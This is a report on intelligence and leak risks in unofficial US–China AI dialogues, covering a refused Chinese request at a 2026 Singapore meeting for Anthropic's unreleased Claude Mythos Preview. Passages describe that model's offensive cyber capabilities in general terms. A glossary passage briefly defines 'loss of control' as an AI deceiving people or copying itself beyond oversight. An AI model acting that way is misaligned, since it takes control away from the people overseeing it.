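# Espionage, information leaks and research security in unofficial cross-border AI dialogues

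## What unofficial AI dialogues are and what could leak from them

Since about 2018, scientists, retired officials and policy experts from the United States and China have met privately to discuss the dangers of artificial intelligence. Their subjects include autonomous weapons, AI in nuclear command, cyberattacks and biological weapons. They do not speak for their governments, and their agreements do not bind any state. Diplomats call formal talks between governments Track I. A Track II dialogue is an unofficial meeting of private citizens from different countries about policy, and a Track 1.5 dialogue is an unofficial meeting that some serving government officials also attend.

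These meetings are useful because informed people speak more freely there than an official delegation can. That openness is also a security concern, because a participant may know how capable an unreleased AI system is or how its developer trained it, and someone else in the room may report to a rival's intelligence service.

### Who meets, and on what terms

Think tanks and universities run most of the dialogues. One of the longest-running pairs the Brookings Institution in Washington with the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing. By January 2025, Brookings (2025) had counted eleven rounds since October 2019, in person and in third countries, with a former under secretary of defense for policy leading the American delegation. The National Committee on US–China Relations and the Center for Strategic and International Studies run others, according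 to NPR's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026).

Some hosts have closer ties to the state. An American non-profit, a Chinese arms control association and China's State Nuclear Security Technology Center organise a dialogue on nuclear security. In July 2026 its members met at the Center's training site in Beijing and discussed AI in nuclear facilities, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *When Official Channels Close, Track IIs Keep Diplomacy Moving*. A month later, the third dialogue in a Track 1.5 series that began in 2023 took place in Beijing. Global Times' *Third China-US Track 1.5 Dialogue held in Beijing* (2026) reported that AI was on the agenda and that the Chinese participants came from government departments, local governments and think tanks, while the American participants included the Asia Society.

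Track II dialogues are less separate from government than the numbering suggests. Before one in Thailand in May 2024, the American team met Pentagon officials from the policy and emerging technology offices, and it planned to see them again afterwards. In DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024), a former senior US official on that team said that people like him "debrief over a beer" with old colleagues, and that he hoped the Chinese did the same. Participants often intend an account of a meeting to reach the other capital, so its arrival there does not necessarily mean that anything has gone wrong.

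Private policy meetings of this sort commonly follow the Chatham House Rule, named after the London policy institute. Under the institute's published wording, participants are "free to use the information received", but they may not reveal who said it or who else was there. A guest can therefore write up a technical point for a ministry without breaking the Rule, provided the report leaves out the names. Where organisers want something stricter, Chatham House suggests holding the event off the record. Both arrangements depend on everyone present acting in good faith, which is in doubt when one participant works for an intelligence service.

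### Why governments put up with them

Sarah Beran was the top China official on President Biden's National Security Council when Beijing broke off direct military talks after Nancy Pelosi's 2022 visit to Taiwan. Beran told NPR that the American side floated ideas in Track II dialogues about how contact might resume, at what level and on what topics. Officials then negotiated over those ideas in formal channels, and Biden and Xi Jinping agreed at their 2023 summit to restore the military dialogue. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general and a regular participant in Track II dialogues, credits years of quiet work there for the two leaders' 2024 agreement that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Both people have a stake in these dialogues, though Beran describes using them from inside government.

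Unofficial dialogues let governments try out ideas without taking responsibility for them. R. David Edelman, a former US official who has spent seven years in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, said in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that governments keep "total deniability" about the results. He added that officials have no time for hundred-hour discussions of a single problem. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, when relations sour, an official who meets the other side on any subject may suffer politically, while a professor or a retired general can still go.

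The Chinese and US governments also have official contact on AI, so unofficial meetings are not the only channel. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported in September that the two governments' teams had discussed AI during trade consultations. Singer (2026), who convenes Track II dialogues for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, argued in May 2026 for starting official talks as well.

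### What there is to lose

Four kinds of information are at stake, and they differ in how easily talk can carry them.

The easiest thing to leak is how advanced a country's or company's AI is, because a single sentence can reveal it. In *Topics for track IIs*, Oliver Guest and Zoe Williams (2024) use the term "unintended capabilities disclosure" for revealing, against a government's wishes, how capable its offensive or dual-use (both civilian and military) AI is. They describe several harms. A rival that learns of a strong AI cyber defence can invest in better attacks or in methods that avoid computers altogether. If it learns that the AI in a power grid is fragile, it can target that system. And a rival that was cautious because it was unsure of the other side's capabilities may grow bolder once it knows them. Whether disclosure also speeds up a race to build AI is less clear. In one of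 the two formal models they compare, more disclosure makes a race more dangerous, while in the other it does so only where a small lead greatly raises the chance of winning.

Leaking knowledge of how to build a system does more lasting damage. Guest and Williams call the spread of such knowledge proliferation when it helps others make AI with offensive or dual-use abilities. The valuable part is often an algorithmic insight, an unpublished idea about how to train or run AI systems better. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a 2026 study by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, reports that between 2012 and 2023 better algorithms halved the computing power a language model needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. On that trend, a developer one year behind on ideas would need almost three times the computing power to keep level,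 which is a serious problem for a country that cannot freely buy chips.

A third kind of information is how a developer protects its assets, most obviously its model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Whoever holds the weights can run the model. A participant couldn't pass on weights in conversation, but could describe who has access to them, what the monitoring misses, or which documented safeguards aren't in place, and a thief could use that later. Stolen weights would also expose some of the algorithmic ideas behind them, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note.

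The last kind of information is who knows what. Any meeting reveals some of this, because everyone present learns the others' names, employers and specialities. That may be more useful to a recruiter than anything on the agenda. The US National Counterintelligence and Security Center (NCSC), which leads American counterintelligence, warns in *Safeguarding Academia* (2025) that a foreign state can gain more from acquiring top talent than from the technology itself.

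### How it could get out

The agenda is the leak route that organisers control. Guest and Williams note that a participant may disclose something deliberately, believing that candour builds trust, or the topic may make disclosure hard to avoid. For example, it is difficult to discuss which research areas a company is investing in without hinting at what it can already do. They list topics that they think carry little risk of leaks, such as lessons learned from national AI regulation. They leave out of scope the possibility that attending makes a participant more vulnerable to espionage, which covers most of the remaining routes, and invite others to study it.

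People also say things they had not planned to say. During one Track II discussion of acceptable error rates for military AI, a Chinese participant remarked that a 75 per cent safety level would do, and when the Americans balked he asked what the cost was: "One dead American?" The former US official who told DefenseScoop the story thought he might have been joking, but the remark still gave the Americans an impression of how a counterpart thought about accidents that no position paper would have given them. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Ahead of Beijing*, American participants in two forums in China say that some of their most substantive conversations took place outside the sessions, in hallways, over meals and in side meetings. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted rated human intelligence threats as highly feasible even for weak adversaries, and the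 study lists casual conversation and conference talks among the ways employees accidentally give away insights.

Elicitation means drawing out information in ordinary conversation without the speaker noticing the purpose. The questioner builds rapport, flatters, asks a leading question and relies on the other person's wish to be helpful or seem knowledgeable, according to training slides from the SECURE Center (2025), which advises American researchers on security. A collector need not be after a secret, and NCSC says the aim may only be to confirm something already half known, to learn what a person has access to, or to judge whether that person might be open to recruitment. One of NCSC's warning signs is a casual acquaintance with unusual interest in, or knowledge of, one's work. Nearly everyone at an expert meeting on AI safety fits that description, so the sign is of little help there.

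Devices are a separate problem, because a laptop holds far more than its owner would ever say. NCSC tells travelling academics to wipe sensitive research and contacts from their laptops and phones beforehand, to use a different phone and email account if they can, and never to leave equipment unattended. DCSA's *Conferences, Conventions, or Tradeshows*, a leaflet from the Pentagon agency that oversees security at defence contractors, says foreign collectors use such events for theft, among other things. The venue matters more here than the agenda, because a hotel in a third country and a state-run centre in Beijing offer very different opportunities to someone seeking physical access to a phone.

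Contact after the meeting is another risk. An exchange of cards can lead to an email, then perhaps to a request for a paper, a paid consultation or an invitation to speak. Each step is normal in academic life, but the British CPNI's *Trusted Research Guidance for Academia* calls traditional academic engagement "an easy route" for a hostile service to reach a researcher, and gives a conference as an example. The risk is greater where the host institute has ties to an intelligence service. It is also the hardest risk to observe, because the organisers of the original dialogue have usually lost track of the contact by the time it turns into something else.

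### Why a participant's employer matters

University professors mostly work towards publication, and much of what they know will be public within a year or two. They could still leak unpublished material, such as early results, failed experiments, practical know-how and papers under review. They can also misjudge what is sensitive. NCSC describes an aerospace engineer at a Michigan university who took on a student from what he believed was a civilian institution in China. It turned out to be a college for military officers, and he said the student had pressed him for sensitive details of his work, apparently for use in military satellites.

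Shanahan, a retired general, was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center. Someone with that background probably cannot explain how to train a frontier model (one of the most capable of its day), but does know how the armed forces think about AI, where their testing is weak and who makes the decisions. Briefings before and after each round of dialogue keep part of that knowledge current. They also give the general a fair idea of what the government would like said, guidance that few other participants have.

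Employees of frontier AI companies are the most difficult participants to include. They may know the abilities of models that nobody outside the company has seen, the methods behind them and the weak points in their protection. Guest and Williams note that developers might therefore be wary of letting staff attend. Yet a dialogue on the safety of advanced AI will struggle to get beyond generalities without the people who build it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues set out five levels of protection, the top two of which are meant to protect against highly capable state adversaries. At those two levels, companies would restrict their researchers' travel and communication, so a firm that adopted them in full could hardly send its researchers to a Track II dialogue.

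### The dispute

Some people see such talks mainly as a chance for Beijing to collect intelligence. NCSC calls the Chinese Communist Party and China's intelligence services the broadest and most persistent espionage threat to the United States, and lists AI experts among the people they try to recruit. When Washington and Beijing agreed in May 2026 to open official AI talks, Senator Richard Blumenthal told Semafor that intellectual property theft was a likely result and that he would be "very wary". His concern about government talks applies at least as strongly to private ones, whose participants often lack a delegation's security staff.

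The United States also collects information through dialogue. Jeannette Chu, formerly the senior export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing, defended the new official channel by arguing that talking shows Washington where Chinese AI is going and what its vulnerabilities are (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). A Chinese security officer could read her remarks as a reason to keep Chinese scientists at home.

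Regular participants tend to regard the risk as real but manageable. The former official who spoke to DefenseScoop was sure that every meeting included somebody "whose job it is to collect information on us". He did not mind, because "we actually want to impart information" and an intelligence report would deliver it faster. This reasoning works for messages that the American side has chosen to send, but not for what a tired participant says at dinner, and it depends on people being able to tell the two apart reliably. Guest and Williams are more cautious and rely on the choice of topics to limit the risk.

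One could also argue that the risk is trivial, because so much about AI is already public and a rival has better ways to get the rest. One of NCSC's own examples supports this view. To illustrate the harm from losing research, it cites a Chinese advance in refuelling nuclear reactors that it attributes largely to publicly available American research, which nobody needed to elicit. Sceptics of this view reply that one can infer little from general openness about the particular things a company has chosen not to publish. They can cite RAND's finding that some of the most valuable insights are small enough to convey in a brief conversation. The strength of their reply depends on who attends the dialogues and what they know, and organisers seldom make either public.

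## The request for Claude Mythos at a Singapore meeting in 2026

In April 2026 the Carnegie Endowment hosted a closed Track II dialogue in Singapore. A representative of a Chinese think tank who was attending asked staff of Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, for access to its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic refused. The New York Times reported the exchange in May, in *China Sought Access to Anthropic's Newest A.I. The Answer Was No.* Outsiders rarely learn what participants in these dialogues ask of each other, so both critics and defenders of the dialogues have reason to cite this exchange as evidence.

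### What the model could do and who had it

Anthropic had announced the model on 7 April without releasing it to the public. The announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), described a general-purpose model that could outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. The model had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser, nearly all without human guidance. One flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, had gone undetected for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. In the Linux kernel, which runs most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control.

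British government testers confirmed much of this, with some caution. According to the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model succeeded 73 per cent of the time on expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute also built a simulated company network that an attacker needs 32 steps to take over, about 20 hours' work for a human. Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in three of its ten attempts, and no earlier model had ever completed them. But the network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. The result therefore shows a danger to small, weakly defended systems and is only weak evidence about well-defended ones. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that in May a newer version completed the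 same attack in six of ten attempts.

At the time of the Singapore meeting, roughly fifty organisations had access to Claude Mythos. They included Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, along with more than forty others that build or maintain critical software. They used the model over the internet to look for flaws in their own systems, so they did not need to hold its weights.

Under the same arrangement, a Chinese bank could have checked its own software for security holes, but a Chinese intelligence service could also have looked for them in other people's software. Anthropic had no reliable way to allow the defensive use while blocking the offensive one. In June it wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built safeguards strong enough for such abilities to be released generally.

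### Who was asking

The representative "cornered" the Anthropic officials and pushed for access, according to Telecomlive's *‘Chinese request’ to Anthropic for the AI model that has scared banks*, a short summary of the Times story. Officials at the White House National Security Council were alarmed when they heard about it. US officials told the Times that Beijing had almost certainly approved the request. Anthropic said the request came from a think tank, not the Chinese government.

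Both statements can be true, because Anthropic was describing who made the request and the officials were describing who approved it. How much the accounts differ depends on what "approved" means. A ministry might have ordered the request, cleared it in advance as one of several talking points, or known of it and not objected. Only an order would make the think tank a messenger for the state. The officials' confidence might rest on intelligence about this request, or on a general view of how Chinese institutes work with their government, which would be much weaker evidence.

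The Chinese government also had no single view of Mythos that the request could have reflected. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at Carnegie, said in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* that he had heard different things from people who deal with different parts of the bureaucracy. Some officials treated the model as another cyber problem they had under control, while others seemed "pretty shook" and wanted to talk about it. Approval from one office would not have meant that the leadership had decided to seek the model. Sheehan also said that Chinese labs test their models for extreme risks far less thoroughly than American labs do, which gives a research institute an innocent reason to want to look at the most capable model available.

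The distinction between think tank and government did not affect the answer. Since September 2025 Anthropic's terms have barred organisations under Chinese control, wherever they operate. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) explained that the law in countries such as China can compel companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, whatever their staff would prefer. On that reasoning, a think tank with no instructions from Beijing is still a risk, because Beijing could instruct it later.

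Carnegie's China specialists did not discuss the incident when they wrote and spoke about AI talks that month. Scott Singer left it out of an article published on the eve of the Trump–Xi summit in May, and Sheehan did not mention it when describing Beijing's reaction to Mythos. Hosts of private meetings have good reason to keep quiet about what guests said, so one can't infer much from their silence.

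### What each side could learn

Nothing in the reporting suggests that anyone in Singapore gave away a secret about Mythos. Anthropic had already chosen to describe the model's abilities at length and name its main partners, so a Chinese participant could learn more from the company's website than from a wary employee. The unintended capabilities disclosure that Guest and Williams describe therefore did not occur here.

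Washington probably learned more than Beijing did. People who already have a tool, or a good substitute, do not usually ask a rival's company for it in front of others. If Beijing approved the request, American officials could infer that some part of the Chinese state wanted Mythos enough to ask for it, and that in April it had neither an equivalent nor dependable covert access. If the think tank acted alone, they learned what one institute wanted. A state with covert access might also ask openly in order to hide that access. This seems far-fetched here, but because it is possible, the request does not prove what China lacked.

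Whatever Washington learned from the request soon became public. In June, Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the Chinese security company 360, called Mythos a "cyber nuclear weapon" that China could not leave in American hands alone, as Shen (2026) reported in *Mutually assured disruption?* By saying publicly that he wanted a Chinese equivalent, Zhou implied that China didn't have one.

The refusal gave Beijing little new information, because the ban on Chinese-controlled organisations had been public for seven months. The think tank could add only that Anthropic's staff would not make a private exception, even for a research institute and under pressure at an unofficial meeting. A vaguer answer would have revealed more. "Not yet" would have suggested that the company was waiting for better safeguards, and "ask Washington" that the government was making the decision.

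Word of the exchange itself did get out, first to the National Security Council and then to the Times, which revealed the host, the city and the substance of a conversation at a closed meeting. Participants may well have expected the government to hear about it, as in the Thailand dialogue, where the American team planned to brief the Pentagon. The newspaper coverage is more damaging to the host. A Chinese scholar who reads it learns that a question asked at one of these meetings can become a story about Chinese espionage, and may ask fewer questions next time.

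### Chinese statements from August to September

The closest thing to a Chinese reply came in August. *China fears US uses AI models as weapons ahead of Xi's visit*, The Standard's summary of Bloomberg reporting, says that Chinese officials were asking why Anthropic denied China access to Mythos for normal purposes, and feared that the United States could use such models as weapons. They had no immediate plans to act against Anthropic, but were preparing countermeasures, possibly including sanctions, in case Washington moved against Chinese AI companies. By then Anthropic had extended access to about 150 more organisations in more than fifteen countries, which made China's exclusion more conspicuous.

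At the end of the month, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV set terms for official AI talks. Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026) reported that under these terms the United States would first have to show that its AI companies were subject to the same safety, disclosure and audit rules. The post also accused Claude of covert monitoring. Officials often use this account to signal policy, but its posts are not binding.

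Named Chinese officials commented in September. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published an essay arguing that a Chinese lead in AI would gravely endanger the world and that the United States should keep restricting chip sales. Castillo and Chan (2026) reported in *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* that a foreign ministry spokesperson responded by condemning "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". Chen Yixin, the head of the Ministry of State Security (MSS), China's main civilian intelligence service, wrote in a journal of China's internet regulator that Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber were signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in cyber capabilities, and warned of serious risks to critical Chinese systems. Martin (2026) noted in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* that Chen did not allege that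 anyone had used either model against China.

Distrust of Anthropic had also spread to researchers. That month, according to *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026), Liu Shengyu of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek wrote in a widely shared blog post that the most advanced AI should be open and cheap for everyone, and that Anthropic could not be trusted to provide it. Dialogues on AI safety need technical people like Liu, who may now be harder to persuade that an American company's safety concerns are sincere.

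These statements are about the model and the company's policies and do not refer to the Singapore meeting. Chinese officials would very likely have made them even if nobody had asked for access there, since Mythos's abilities and the ban on Chinese customers were both public.

### Whether the episode counts against dialogues

Critics can point out that the meeting put a Chinese institute, possibly acting for the state, in direct contact with employees who had inside knowledge of an unreleased model. Those employees refused access, but someone else, embarrassed at having to refuse, might have offered something smaller, such as a remark about which kinds of system the model handles badly or a guess at when the next version would be ready. Neither would have needed the company's permission. A large request that is bound to fail can lead to such disclosures, whether or not the person making it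 intends this.

The representative asked for Mythos openly, which is close to the opposite of elicitation, where the asker hides what they want. The employees could not have granted access themselves, because it required a company decision and an account. The think tank could have applied by email and received the same answer. The meeting created a risk only through whatever else people said in the conversation around the request, and no report describes such a leak.

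A Chinese organisation that wanted an Anthropic model may have had more promising options than asking for Claude Mythos in Singapore. In June the US government restricted exports of Mythos 5, a later model, partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had gained access, according to a Semafor report cited in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic export limits tied to suspected Chinese access* (2026). It was unclear what evidence the government had. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) reported Anthropic's statement that the White House had not raised Chinese access in their conversations. Bloomberg noted that the ban had not effectively stopped Chinese companies from using Anthropic's products, and that Anthropic had accused Alibaba of using thousands of fraudulent accounts.

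The case that the dialogue worked is weaker than it first looks. A Chinese participant asked a direct question and got a clear answer, and word reached Washington within weeks, which is roughly what people mean by a back channel. But the answer was already public, and Chinese officials were still asking in August why the company had given it. The reported American reaction was alarm, and there is little sign that the exchange reassured anyone.

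The request also does not explain why AI returned to the official agenda that spring. A Treasury official had said on 24 April, well before the Times story appeared, that the two presidents would discuss AI. Julian Gewirtz, a former senior director for China at the National Security Council, told ChinaTalk that Mythos itself appeared to be the reason the Trump administration changed its mind.

A more useful dialogue would have moved on from access to something the two sides could share. Singer's *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026) proposes comparing methods of testing models for extreme risks while withholding details such as the prompts used to extract sensitive information. Sheehan favours similar talks but warns that learning how to test for an ability can help someone build it. Some Chinese experts fear that joint testing would let Americans collect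 intelligence on Chinese AI companies, according to Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, whose author has taken part in Track II exchanges.

The Singapore case does not show how often such meetings leak information, because what the public heard about was an open request that the company refused. A participant who learned something valuable over dinner would have no reason to mention it, and the person who revealed it might have done so without noticing.

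## What participants in the Brookings–Tsinghua and IDAIS dialogues share

The organisers of the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue and the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series that brings together leading scientists, publish some of their work, so these dialogues offer better evidence about ordinary meetings than the Singapore request does. Most of what they publish consists of definitions, hypothetical scenarios and policy proposals, and an outsider could have written nearly all of it from public sources. Participants say they also learn how the other side thinks, which is harder to learn from documents.

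### Who takes part in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue

The Chinese host is Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS). The dialogue had reached fourteen rounds by June 2026, according to Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026) in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* (2024) says the teams met online during the pandemic and otherwise in neutral countries, with funding from the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation. They met in Dubai in November 2025 and in Munich in February 2026. CISS (2026) put attendance at the Munich meeting at more than forty.

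CISS's interim report on the dialogue (2024) names seventeen members of the Chinese team. Most are university scholars. Two are retired senior colonels who worked at China's National Defense University, and one directs an institute at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank tied to the MSS. The list ends with "a few important team members who prefer not to be identified". The Americans may well know who these unnamed members are, but outsiders cannot tell what they know or whom they work for, and the risk of a leak depends heavily on both.

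Chris Meserole helped start the dialogue on the American side while he was at Brookings. By January 2025, when he spoke in Brookings' public webinar *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025), he was running the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that leading AI developers set up. He said he had taken part in about eleven rounds of the dialogue. Someone who runs such a body may hear about companies' unpublished safety work without working for any of them.

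What people say in a round also reaches people who did not attend. Xiao Qian, CISS's deputy director, told the webinar that the Chinese side has more than twenty experts, who do not all come to every meeting but contribute to the project and hold internal discussions between rounds. CISS also does research for Chinese ministries, including the foreign affairs and science and technology ministries. A useful remark in Munich could therefore reach Chinese officials through ordinary research work, without any spying.

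### How the teams exchange information

Meserole said that the teams agreed at the start to keep the dialogue private and published nothing about it for a few years. Before the early rounds, the two sides exchanged memos. He thought the most valuable were those in which each side explained how it understood AI systems to fail. If Americans think their Chinese counterparts do not understand that military AI can fail, they may expect China to deploy it without safeguards and conclude that the United States should cut corners too. A memo showing that the other side understands the danger weakens the case for doing so.

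Such a memo could give away too much if it described a specific system. Textbooks already cover the general point that AI systems become unreliable when conditions differ from those in their training data, but an adversary who learned how the vision system in a particular American drone fails would know how to defeat it. Meserole did not say how specific the memos were, though his purpose required only general ones.

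The teams also work through invented crises. Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution designed many of them so that nobody could tell which country was the United States and which was China. When the teams meet in person, Americans and Chinese sometimes play on the same side, for example to handle an accident involving an AI-enabled weapon. Participants in the series that met in Thailand worked through a similar exercise with countries called "Green-Land" and "Blue-Land", according to DefenseScoop. Players can discuss how an accident might escalate without saying what their own armed forces would do.

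The scenarios still reveal some information. The two teams took turns proposing them, and Schneider said the differences between their proposals showed where each side saw the biggest dangers. She regarded this as a benefit of the exercise, but an intelligence analyst would also value the information, and nobody would have to break a rule to collect it.

### The glossary of AI terms

Much of the teams' published work consists of parallel glossaries, one by the American experts and one by the Chinese. CISS proposed 64 terms for the project and Brookings 42. At the Munich round in February 2024, the teams discussed the first six, which included autonomous weapons systems and human-machine interaction. Brookings said the teams were comparing definitions that the two governments' agencies had already published, not trying to agree on shared ones. CISS reported that 25 terms had achieved "joint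 interpretation", which sounds closer to agreement. The phrase may only mean that both teams had interpreted those terms, but the hosts' accounts do not match exactly.

The American half, Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024), relies mainly on public documents, taking many definitions from the Pentagon's military dictionary, its directive on autonomous weapons and publications of the US standards agency. It also includes original entries, such as one defining "strategic stability" as a temporary condition in which neither side has a rational incentive to start using military force against the other. Such an entry shows how the experts think about a problem without revealing what any American system can do. The Chinese half, CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024), begins just as generally, defining weapons as instruments for killing enemy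 forces, destroying facilities or defending against attack.

Later work covered more abstract dangers. At the twelfth round, in February 2025, the teams exchanged twenty terms about AI risk and each side defined nine of them, according to CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). The next two rounds discussed what "loss of control" means. The American experts use the term for cases where people can no longer direct or oversee an AI system, for example because it deceives them or copies itself.

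The discussions behind the definitions were probably more informative than the definitions themselves. Dong Ting, a CISS researcher who joined the terminology group in 2023, said that members discussing "meaningful human control" worked out how each country's security culture shaped its view of AI. Shanahan similarly said that the two sides in his own dialogue talked past each other on lethal autonomous weapons until both wrote down what they meant. A military planner would want to know about such a difference in definitions because it affects which weapons a Chinese promise of restraint would cover.

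Openness may be riskier for the Chinese participants. Schneider pointed out in 2025 that the United States had published policies on military AI, while the Americans were still waiting for comparable documents from China. An American can therefore answer many questions by quoting a directive, but a Chinese expert may have to go beyond what Beijing has released to answer in equal detail.

### The essays on non-state actors

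In Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, two American and two Chinese members of the dialogue discuss whether their countries could cooperate against terrorists and criminals who misuse AI. Kyle Chan writes that his opening essay builds on remarks Colin Kahl, the head of the American delegation, made in a closed session at the most recent round. He does not say which points were Kahl's. The table lists the main statements in the collection and marks those that might draw on non-public knowledge.

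| Statement | Author | Likely basis | Non-public knowledge? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few hundred dollars buys access to models that reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad | Chan | Published prices and results | No |
| Malicious groups could use AI for cyberattacks, deepfakes, phishing, biological weapons and autonomous drones, among other things | Chan | Widely discussed risks, perhaps following Kahl's remarks | Possibly in the selection, not in the facts |
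| The two countries should agree on common safety guidelines, share information about misuse and set up an emergency channel | Chan | Policy proposals, perhaps following Kahl's remarks | Possibly in their origin |
| AI and biology are harder to regulate than nuclear technology, because computers and laboratories are less conspicuous | Michael O'Hanlon | General knowledge of arms control | No |
| AI design tools are most dangerous where laboratory oversight is weak and practical know-how circulates online | Qi Haotian | Policy reasoning | No |
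| Different views of the threat, different policies and a change of US administration kept the official AI talks of 2024 from achieving much | Zheng Lefeng | A judgement about a closed government meeting | Possibly; Zheng does not give a source |

Zheng's statement looks the most like inside information, but the failure of the 2024 talks was public knowledge. Ryan Hass, who directs Brookings' China Center, later called them "shambolic" on a Brookings podcast and blamed poor preparation. Kahl's remarks are the only closed-session material that the essays acknowledge using. Chan develops them into a list of types of attack but doesn't explain how to carry them out, so the list would not help anyone build a dangerous system or break into one.

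Chan proposes the most sensitive exchange in the collection, in which the two countries would share examples of prompts and outputs from real misuse attempts, along with information on the people likely to be responsible. Such examples could show an attacker which methods work. Chan expects government agencies and industry groups to do the sharing, and they could decide in advance what to release. Experts at a Track II dialogue would usually have neither the data nor the authority to share it.

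### The June 2026 report and the change of subject

CISS's June 2026 report has five authors, all Chinese, so it is not a joint document. They wrote that they had drawn on insights from earlier sessions, but they also seldom said which insights these were. Lu Chuanying's essay uses published plans and executive orders to describe how each country is approaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that could match people across most intellectual tasks. Dong's essay has more about the dialogues, which Dong had observed for years. Dong wrote that the agenda had expanded from military AI to include frontier models, biosecurity and cybersecurity, while disinformation had barely come up. Xiao reported that experts on both sides had similar worries. Neither observation reveals anything about a country's technology.

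Qi's essay describes how two governments might exchange limited information during an AI-related crisis. They would use a short template covering when the incident happened, which sector it affected, how confident they were about who was responsible, any signs of deception, and what they had done to contain it. This would help them establish whether the danger was real and spreading. Qi also raises the possibility of one day sharing some testing practices and safety-related information about algorithms, which could expose far more.

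Recent rounds have covered topics closer to what AI companies know. CISS's account of the thirteenth round (2025) says the Dubai meeting included an exercise on inconsistent behaviour by AI systems. In Munich in 2026, the teams discussed how to keep AI systems aligned with human intentions so that people do not lose control of them. The shift makes sense because, as Xiao and Zhu argue in *Opportunities in Dialogues Regarding AI*, agreement may be easier to reach on wider social governance than on sensitive military matters.

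The change also alters the risk, because experts can define an unmanned aircraft using government documents, but some of the best knowledge about keeping advanced models under control belongs to their developers, who may not have published it. CISS summed up the Munich discussion of this subject in part of a sentence. Outsiders can therefore read almost nothing about the conversation where a company's unpublished work would have been most relevant, although they can read pages of weapons definitions.

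A parallel series with Europeans suggests that publications would look much the same even with company staff present. Technology companies took part in four China–Europe meetings in 2024 and 2025. The hosts' report, CISS's *Summary and Key Outcomes* (2026), attributes nothing to any company. It covers well-known problems such as biased algorithms and overreliance on AI advice, and scenarios such as a military system mistaking a civilian ship for a threat.

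### IDAIS and the Venice statement

IDAIS participants meet largely to publish. They met in Oxford in 2023 and in Beijing and Venice in 2024, and IDAIS lists another meeting in Shanghai in July 2025. The Venice participants included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, who have all won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. They spent the first half of the event on a joint statement and then presented it to policy experts, including former heads of state, according to *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), an announcement from FAR.AI, the organisation behind the event's host.

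The scientists also sign their statements, and the participants' page, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, shows which ones each person signed. Outsiders, including recruiters, can then look up the signatories' employers and specialities. Someone could attend without signing, but the public can still learn more about the participants from this list than from CISS when it leaves out some of its team.

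One of the main proposals from Venice is to research ways of verifying AI safety claims. A government that limits dangerous AI will want to know whether others are doing the same, and it can't simply take a developer's or a rival state's word for it. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) calls for research into ways of checking a developer's test results and whether its promised safeguards are in place. Later methods might let one state check another's declarations about large training runs. The signatories mention independent audits, automatic software logs and mechanisms built into AI chips, and they want the methods to protect private information. They propose international funds for the research.

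All of this work still has to be done. The signatories do not explain how a chip mechanism would work or how someone might defeat it, and they disclose no test results from an unreleased model. A discussion among specialists about a particular mechanism's weaknesses would be more sensitive. Guest and Williams assess verification research as a topic for dialogues. The audits the statement recommends would also expose far more than the Venice meeting did, because auditors would need access to developers' staff, systems and records.

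A consensus statement is poor evidence of what participants said in the discussions behind it. Every signatory has to accept the text, so an indiscreet remark or a minority view is unlikely to appear in it. Some participants may also know much more than the statement contains. Guest and Williams note that the signatories of the earlier Beijing statement included people from companies, and one of the Venice convenors, Ya-Qin Zhang, is a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu.

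### What participants say about candour

People who attend these dialogues describe them as frank, but not as based on trust between the two countries. David Edelman told the Brookings podcast that the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue takes place in a context "not of mutual trust, but of mutual interest". He also said that a Track II dialogue can never claim better access than official talks. The most revealing remark he reported was an admission from Beijing that the technology was moving too fast for the Chinese government to keep up. He had often heard Americans say the same of Washington, but thought it significant coming from China.

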